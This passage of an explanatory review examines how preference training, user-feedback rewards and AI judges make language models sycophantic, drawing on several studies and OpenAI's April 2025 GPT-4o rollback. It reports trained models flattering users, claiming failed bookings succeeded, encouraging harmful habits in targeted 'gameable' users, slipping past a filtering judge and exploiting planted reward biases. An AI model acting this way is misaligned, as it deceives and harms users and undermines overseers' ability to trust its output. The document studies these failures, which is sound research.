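Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. If agreement alone decides the reward, raters who favour it 51% of the time produce the same 76% agreement as raters who favour it 99% of the time. Real rewards also depend on clarity, length and other qualities. Suppose these vary equally among agreeing and correcting answers and spread the scores with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-4 then raises agreement from 30% to only about 39%, since many answers win for other reasons. The RLHF figures don't change, because the other qualities contribute the same factor for agreeing and correcting answers, and it cancels. A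 small reward gap amid a lot of other variation is therefore less of a worry for best-of-N than for RLHF.

### How raters' choices become a reward gap

The reward gap has to come from somewhere, and only some comparisons can supply it. If both answers in a pair endorse the user's belief, the rater's choice shows which endorsement is better. It says nothing about whether endorsing beats correcting. The same goes for a pair of corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs, with one answer of each sort, and define a bias statistic:

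B = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. With unlimited data, and if Bradley-Terry describes the raters correctly, B equals the reward gap.

The two-point margins for wrong agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in the preference datasets were small mostly because few pairs were mixed. In mixed pairs alone, wrong agreement won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena. In the worked example, at β = 10, those win rates would raise a model's agreement from 30% to about 92% and 76%, respectively, while the even split in Community Alignment would leave it at 30%. These are rough illustrations, since a pooled win rate is not an average of log-odds, but they show why a two-point margin doesn't mean that training will have a small effect.

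Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still receive a lower average reward, because the Bradley-Terry model bases rewards on log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is grovelling and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of these comparisons. But their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595), or about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. The grovelling answer pulls the average below zero because the model has to give a very low score to an answer that almost always loses.

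The reward can also favour agreement even though raters prefer the correction in most pairs, if a tenth of the corrections are so rude or garbled that raters almost never choose them. Developers who want less sycophancy then have reason to improve the worst corrections in their data as well as to remove flattery.

Real raters may also fit Bradley-Terry badly. The model requires log-odds to add up: the log-odds of a over c plus those of c over d must equal those of a over d. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers whose preferences break this rule, with a B of about +0.32 and yet a fitted reward gap of about −0.07. Their guarantee for imperfect fits is

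reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. In the worked example, with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and an average error of three percentage points, the gap is at least 0.22. With an error of seven points the guarantee is gone, though the gap may well still be positive.

The paper conjectures that raters who label answers to their own prompts favour agreement most, because they share the prompts' misconceptions.

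### Rare answers with very high rewards

Strong optimisation can have the opposite effect to the one the reward gap suggests. The gap compares average rewards, but exp(βr) grows so fast that at high β a few answers with exceptionally high rewards outweigh all the rest.

Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5% are brilliant, with a reward of 3. Corrections then average 0.15, which is 0.85 less than agreement. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time agrees 38% of the time at β = 0.5 and 37% at β = 1. At β = 2 it agrees only 13% of the time, because most of its answers are now brilliant corrections.

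Hard optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, which helps only if those answers are corrections. A rare, exceptionally well-argued falsehood can score highest even where corrections score better on average. A developer who plans to optimise hard should therefore compare the highest-scoring corrections and falsehoods as well as the average scores.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

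Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. The user either suggested an answer hesitantly ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or questioned the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. One question was whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In an agreeing answer, the model told the user they were "basically right", and in a correcting one, it explained that muscle cannot turn into fat.

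Public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer. It was similar for all the reward models, with no obvious improvement in the larger ones.

So the correction received the higher reward on most prompts. This fits the mixed preferences in the human data, and it means that training with these rewards should reduce sycophancy on many questions but increase it on others.

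The 30% to 40% figure is only an approximate measure of bias towards agreement. The two instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would favour the supportive set for that reason alone. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Not every prompt contained a real mistake either. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and there is nothing wrong with agreeing.

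The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of their gap, then applied best-of-N to a different model, which had 8 billion parameters and had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Across the full set of prompts, a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with the user more often than the original did.

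Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winners. The result is still informative, because a gap measured on one model's instructed answers carried over to another model's unprompted answers. But the experiment begins with a finished reward model, so it doesn't show how much of each gap came from human raters and how much from errors in learning their preferences. The comparison with reinforcement learning uses only one pair of models.

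### What the theory leaves out

The theorems assume that the reward model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and can learn any function, and that training reaches the ideal policy exactly. Real reward models learn from limited data and make mistakes, and under strong optimization a policy can exploit those mistakes, including those unrelated to agreement. The 96% in the worked example depends on the formula's assumptions and is not a forecast for any actual assistant.

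The formulas also treat each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answer about flu without affecting its answer about tax. This simplification matters more for the idea of a habit, because a neural network uses the same parameters for both answers. Training on one prompt can therefore change the model's answers to others. The theory explains how agreement grows on a prompt where the reward favours it, but not how far the tendency generalises, which is a large part of what people mean when they call a model sycophantic.

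Based on the mathematics, one possible remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement from rising above its initial 30%. This would not reduce the agreement already present before training.

### Was the model sycophantic already?

The 30% must come from earlier training, because no amount of preference optimisation produces any agreement if p is zero. The base policy in these formulas is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but the dispute over where the agreement originates is largely about pretraining, which comes before that.

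The dispute goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which tested Anthropic models of many sizes. In its prompts, a user gives a short biography and an opinion on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half the time. Larger models sided with the user much more often. The pattern was present before any RLHF, and more RLHF steps changed it little.

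Perez and colleagues suggested that web text contains many conversations between people who share the same views. On that account, a pretrained model agrees with the user because it is continuing a familiar type of conversation, in which speakers usually agree, rather than because it is trying to please anyone.

Other measurements disagreed, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) collects the conflicting reports. Someone who reran the AI-research test on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or no sycophancy, and only some later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Wei and colleagues (2023) did find sycophancy in pretrained Google models with 62 billion parameters or more, and instruction tuning increased it. More recent papers variously report that small pretrained models abandon their answers about half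 the time when challenged, that pretrained models "barely cave", and that the tendency to give way grows mainly during preference training.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of this conflict comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the user's claim moves the model (the push) and how far ahead the model's own answer initially was (the lead). The answer flips to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. They measured both in 13 versions of open models from five lineages, from pretraining to release, by reading the probabilities each model assigned to multiple-choice options.

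Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. A released model can therefore change its answer less often than its pretrained version even though the user's claim influences it just as much. A developer who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy, when it had mainly made the model firmer in its answers, including the wrong ones.

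Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by push. These models also ranked sources in much the same way as the post-trained models built from them, with a professor counting for more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, ten for each lineage and dataset, the same source counted for more before and after post-training.

This early deference is weaker than it appears, because simply mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") also made the models more likely to choose it. The mention alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the pretrained models, an endorsement from a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention. In three of the five lineages, later training raised this to between two and four units by release.

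Released models gave way in conversation more often than pretrained models did. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept it. Most of the released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers, and some dropped around half of their highest-confidence ones. When the user's reply named another option, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% that followed the same sentence when it came before the question.

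Preference training doesn't seem to have started the flattery. In the two model families whose intermediate versions are public, it was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then increased it in one and reduced it in the other.

This explains a good part of the dispute. Perez and colleagues measured how often models agreed with an opinion in the prompt, and found such agreement in pretrained models. Studies in which a user challenges the assistant's answer tend to find that assistants learned after pretraining to give way. This may not explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretrained models scored so differently on similar prompts. Differences in pretraining data are a plausible reason.

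The division is less clear in a larger study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which followed 30 open model lineages through 741 saved versions, 504 of them from pretraining. The researchers showed each model a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in biscuits for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the model's first verdict for it. They then compared how often the verdict changed after a user's disagreement and after a neutral remark.

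In most lineages, the models tended to reverse their answers after an opposing opinion even before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the extra rate of reversal after such an opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, just as instruction-style data entered the later part of pretraining. The rate stayed low in Apertus 8B until supervised fine-tuning, while K2-Horizon showed the tendency from its first available version. Across 29 lineages, the rate typically changed by 0.11 between the pretrained and the released model, sometimes up and sometimes down.

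That appears to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the tests differ. Huang and Cai planted verdicts in the model's answers, and a model may abandon a planted verdict more easily than one it reached itself. Some of the planted verdicts were wrong, so some of the reversals they counted were improvements. Their headline figures also come from tests in which the user states an opposing opinion. Under that kind of pressure, Yao and colleagues also found that one pretrained model, Llama 3.1, switched about half of its answers. The safest conclusion from both studies is that supervised fine-tuning and instruction-style data can make a model give way before it has seen any preference pairs.

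Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In the three open models they studied, the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, but they note that preference-trained models had written much of the fine-tuning data. Recent pretraining data also contains a lot of text from earlier assistants. If preference training made those assistants agreeable, a new model can learn the habit by imitating them. Imitation can't explain agreeableness in the models that Perez and colleagues tested, which came before ChatGPT and the large amount of text it produced.

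The common claim that RLHF causes sycophancy is too strong as a general explanation of its origin. The evidence from open models is still compatible with the amplification theory, because that theory concerns individual prompts. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, training can change a model's behaviour a lot while its average sycophancy score barely moves or even falls.

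Huang and Cai tested how well earlier versions of a released model predict which questions it gives way on most, after allowing for verdicts that change even without pressure. In the three lineages they examined most closely, versions from pretraining removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error. For six released models, when the user stated an opposing opinion, the version saved just after preference training removed 85% to 98% of that error. The best predictor among models trained from the same pretrained model by another route removed at most 44%. Some of the similarity between the preference-trained version and the release is expected, because little training separates them. But two assistants with the same pretraining and similar average scores can give way on different questions, so a developer has to test each one to find out which.

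## What happens when a model is trained to be liked?

Preference datasets come from people asked to compare answers. A company with a popular chatbot can also draw on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their emoji, and whether they return the next day. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such feedback to ChatGPT's training, and it withdrew the resulting model within days.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

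OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately about the flattery. To make fun of the model, one user proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times). According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

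OpenAI develops and tests many small post-training changes separately, then combines them in a single model. The candidates for this update included better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the user feedback probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

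The RLHF formula shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this in combination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, β is 10, and the combined reward is 0.2 higher for correcting the belief than for agreeing with it. The trained model then agrees about 5% of the time. A change that shifts the reward difference by 0.1 towards agreement raises this to 14%, an increase that a team testing that change alone might overlook. After three such changes, the reward is 0.1 higher for agreeing, and the model agrees 54% of the time.

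### Why the tests passed

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back daily. The test was unlikely to reveal a problem because it measured much the same thing the new reward signal had encouraged, namely users' approval.

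In the remaining check, experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI wrote that their concern was more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The newspaper reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether anyone named the problem before launch, but they agree that the company chose to rely on good numbers over the impressions of a few experts, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

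### How firm is OpenAI's explanation?

OpenAI knows what it put into the update, what its tests showed and why it went ahead, so those parts of its account are fairly reliable. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. It gave as an "early assessment" its view that changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic, and it introduced the claim about the primary reward signal with "we believe". It had seen remembered conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. It did not describe training the same model again without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test.

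OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published earlier the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also said OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, whereas the fuller account presents a reward signal based on them as new. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in a different way, but the company did not explain the difference.

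According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who later reviewed what went into HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's suspicion, but the staff reached their conclusion in a hurry. OpenAI restored GG, an update from late March, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes GG. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else must have made GG flatter people.

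### A heart as the reward

Meta, which runs the chatbot Meta AI, has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much they were rewarded for "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers first trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would. They added its score to rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), then tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

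| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a cheerier tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. This happened because people often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

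OpenAI's tone team had the opposite complaint about HH, that it kept trying to prolong conversations. Rewarding a model for approval trains it to do whatever happens to accompany approval in a particular product, and the developer may not be able to predict what that is.

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so it is unclear whether the extra hearts came with more agreement with users' mistakes. There is reason to suspect they did, because the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies and sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, which people seldom reward with a heart. Any protection for unwelcome corrections would have had to come from the other two rewards.

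### Simulated users who could be won over

Five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how much training on approval could change a model's behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. They gave it four kinds of conversation, in which users wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, asked for a booking that would fail without their seeing it, wondered whether to try something risky, or raised a political question.

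A second language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups with KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need good and bad examples to be paired. Then they collected new conversations and repeated the process.

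The model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan". It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of risky choices, and agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the conversations about harmful habits more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. They called the first group "gameable", and background notes described its members as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. In another variant, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour,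 and the model learned to encourage people who liked red. A model can learn to use any cue that predicts approval, and a chatbot that remembers its users has many such cues.

The remedies worked badly. The first was to mix ordinary safety data, including comparisons from HH-RLHF, into each training round. Even when this made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful habits. But it improved the model's scores on public benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have overestimated the model.

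The second remedy used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it failed on bookings. The model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking people out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed much of this, although it had been told to look for deception about errors. In the conversations about habits and politics, the judge caught most of the bad examples, but the model still produced harmful replies after training, even though only borderline ones remained in the training data.

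Williams and colleagues also tested the trained models with Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. The scores often barely changed, and when 2% of the users in training were gameable, they matched the original model's. A general sycophancy test before launch would therefore have missed this behaviour. Finding it would have required prompts like those used in training, including the cues that distinguished the gameable users.

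These experiments are better evidence of what optimisation can find than of what models learn from real users. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the risky option enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. User approval was also the only reward in the main runs, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined it with several others. The researchers' argument that a small gameable minority is enough partly answers this objection, since one user in fifty would plausibly reward encouragement in a bad habit. The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

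### Training a warmer manner

Users who reward an answer are judging its content and tone together. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried to change only the tone. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer. Its instructions, printed in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to preserve all facts while validating feelings, offering reassurance and writing as if to a trusted friend.

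The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. This stage involved no raters or reward. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, sometimes adding a remark about the user's mood or stating a false belief ("I think the answer is London").

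| What the prompt contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test, so an extra seven points is a large increase. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for the question alone is lower. Accuracy fell most on the medical questions, by 8.6 points.

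Roughly four of the 11 points in the false-belief row are sycophancy. Even when the user expressed no belief, the warm models made about seven points more errors, so the user's belief accounts for only the rest. Agreement with false beliefs did increase, but the increase was smaller than the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models (Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition. The warm models mostly scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest Llama did worse on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about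 as often as before. They also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point increase in errors to 7.0 points.

### Warmth or forgetting?

The cold control can't rule out damage from the fine-tuning itself, because a direct and concise style might improve accuracy and hide that damage. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters separately on the original replies and on warm rewrites.

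Training on the unchanged, neutral replies often lowered accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. On the test of common misconceptions, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. On trivia, Llama lost 6 points with warm replies and 2 with neutral ones, and Qwen lost 9 and 5, but the DeepSeek model lost only 5 points with warm replies and 14 with neutral ones. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests, which makes a model lose abilities it had before.

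That is a serious objection to attributing all 7.4 points to warmth. But it doesn't fully explain why the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations, mostly kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may forget more easily. The most useful missing experiment would be to train the original larger models on a neutral version of the original training set.

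The newer study is largely inconclusive about sycophancy itself. On its opinion questions, which came from Perez and colleagues, the three models sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time before any further training. That left little room for an increase, and agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily a fault. The best evidence that warmth training increases inappropriate agreement is still the extra errors models made after users stated a false belief or expressed sadness. But forgetting could have contributed to those errors, since a user can more easily sway a model that is less confident in its answer.

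### Approval and a pleasant manner are different targets

Suppose a user insists that antibiotics cure flu. If the model is rewarded for the user's approval, a correction may score lower than an endorsement simply because the user doesn't want to be corrected. A kind correction can score as well as a kind endorsement if the reward is for a kind tone instead. According to the covariance formula, rewarding kindness then increases agreement only to the extent that the model's kinder answers already tend to agree more with the user.

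Developers can weaken that association with examples of warm disagreement, though it may well exist in ordinary conversation, where people soften or withhold criticism to be nice. When users reward agreement itself, such examples help only if people like a tactful correction nearly as much as agreement. The low ratings for Naveed and Fain's respectful but firm assistant are a reason to doubt that they do.

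There is some direct evidence that models can separate warmth from sycophancy. *FIGS* tested current models with a system prompt that asked for proportionate warmth and for holding a position under pressure. The prompt cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the models still acknowledged users' feelings appropriately in nearly every sample. A strictly factual prompt cut sycophancy further, but the models then failed to acknowledge feelings appropriately in 8% to 42% of samples, depending on the model. *FIGS* tuned the warm prompt on its own test, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

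Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that generic warmth training made two of four small models more willing to comply with harmful requests. When they rewrote the training conversations so that the user was blunt and sceptical and the assistant was warm and calming, all four models became warmer than the originals and complied less often. The result suggests that what warmth is paired with in the training data matters more than warmth itself, although compliance with harmful requests isn't sycophancy.

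Researchers have done much less testing of what happens when a model is directly rewarded for its manner. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with additional reward terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, factual recall and honesty fell, and the model sided with users slightly more often. This was a single run on one small model, and the reward did not depend on whether the empathetic answers were true.

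## Does the problem go away when AI models supply the preferences?

Replacing human raters with AI models removes raters who enjoy being agreed with, but it doesn't reliably remove sycophancy. An AI judge can reward agreement because of how its instructions are worded. Training on a dataset can also make a model give in under pressure, even when almost none of the dataset's answers are sycophantic.

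### What a rubric for supportiveness rewards

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge's rubric for an ordinary good quality, such as supportiveness, could make a model more sycophantic by accident. They had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, write the rubrics, and their request did not mention sycophancy. Several rubrics still discouraged correcting the user. The social harmony rubric favours answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the courtesy rubric favours answers that never contradict the user.

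The researchers paired each rubric with an opposing one (for social harmony, one that rewards willingness to disagree). They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for 1,000 steps under each rubric. They took the prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF but did not use the human votes in those datasets.

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

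advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in scores count as much as a large one, which matters for sycophancy. Suppose seven answers score 4 out of 5 and the only one that flatters the user scores 5. Training strongly reinforces the flattering answer, just as it would if the others had scored 1. A judge that consistently scores agreement slightly higher can therefore have a large influence when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

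The researchers then tested each trained model on about 3,300 messages written to invite wrong agreement. The models trained to emphasise the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposing rubrics. The rate was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at six points.

A model trained under a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so the emphasised rubrics added only about two points. The remaining point came from opposing rubrics that rewarded correction. This is a small effect for rubrics that penalise disagreement so explicitly. It might have grown with longer training, since the gap between paired rubrics widened from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000.

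The researchers also chose these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. They started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values that appear in real conversations with AI. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy, and the researchers kept 200 that had high ratings and were used often. For each of these, the model considered 20 situations with two answers, one of them sycophantic, and predicted which answer a judge devoted to that value would prefer. The researchers drew the final 20 values from those for which the model most often predicted the sycophantic answer.

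When the researchers repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, the effect varied. Emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often real rubrics do. A simple precaution is to check a rubric for phrases that penalise correction before training on it.

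### Biases that are not in the rubric

A judge can also have its own biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups. When the judge rewarded self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on a test of health advice, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus.

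The model tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers. On instruction-following prompts, it began exploiting a bonus for particular words at around step 116 and one for self-praise, which good answers seldom contained, at around step 478. The experiments did not include a planted bias towards agreement. But where users are mostly right, good answers mostly agree with them, so such a bias should be among the easier ones to find.

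A judge's preferences can reach the model it scores even when they are unrelated to the task. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model wrote lists of invented words or plain numbers, and a judge told to love a particular animal scored them. The trained model's preference shifted towards that animal in 17 of 48 set-ups, although it never saw the animal's name. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different model family. They also report some transfer from judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They didn't test sycophancy, but their results suggest that a carefully worded rubric may not be enough if the judge is sycophantic.

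### Pairs from a strong model and a weak one

Developers can also build preference pairs without comparing the answers. In a method called delta learning, a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model writes every rejected one. The model being trained is supposed to learn from the difference in quality.

The Allen Institute for AI used this recipe for about half of the preference data behind OLMo 3. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers in 125,000 pairs, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For another 125,000 pairs, the developers drew answers from 23 models and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

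Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how this data affected the 7-billion-parameter version. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They challenged each correct answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one.

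OLMo 3 gave way 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the DPO stage. The final stage of reinforcement learning left the rate almost unchanged. Most of the increase came from the strong-weak pairs. Training on those pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the full dataset, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a rate of 21%.

The researchers then swapped the labels, so that the weak model's answers became the chosen ones. The rate fell from 35% (38.1% in their detailed results) to 0.6%, well below where the student had started. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the drop is strong evidence that the direction of the contrast matters.

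However, swapping the labels does not solve the problem. The model trained on swapped labels learned to write like a very weak model, and its score on the full question set fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

### Why the ratio between the teachers matters

DPO can make a student more sycophantic than either of the models it learns from. Blank and colleagues explain this with the reward implicit in the data. Suppose the chosen teacher C gives an answer y with probability p_C(y) and the rejected teacher R gives it with probability p_R(y). Someone who sees two unlabelled answers, a and b, can work out the probability that a is the chosen one:

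p_C(a)·p_R(b) / [p_C(a)·p_R(b) + p_C(b)·p_R(a)] = σ(log[p_C(a)/p_R(a)] − log[p_C(b)/p_R(b)]).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]. A behaviour can therefore get a high reward even if the strong teacher rarely shows it, as long as the weak teacher shows it far less. Qwen3-32B gave way on 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3-0.6B on 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20.

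To test this, the researchers trained 15 more students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The table gives some of the results. The student's rate before this training was 12.5%.

| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's rate |
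|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

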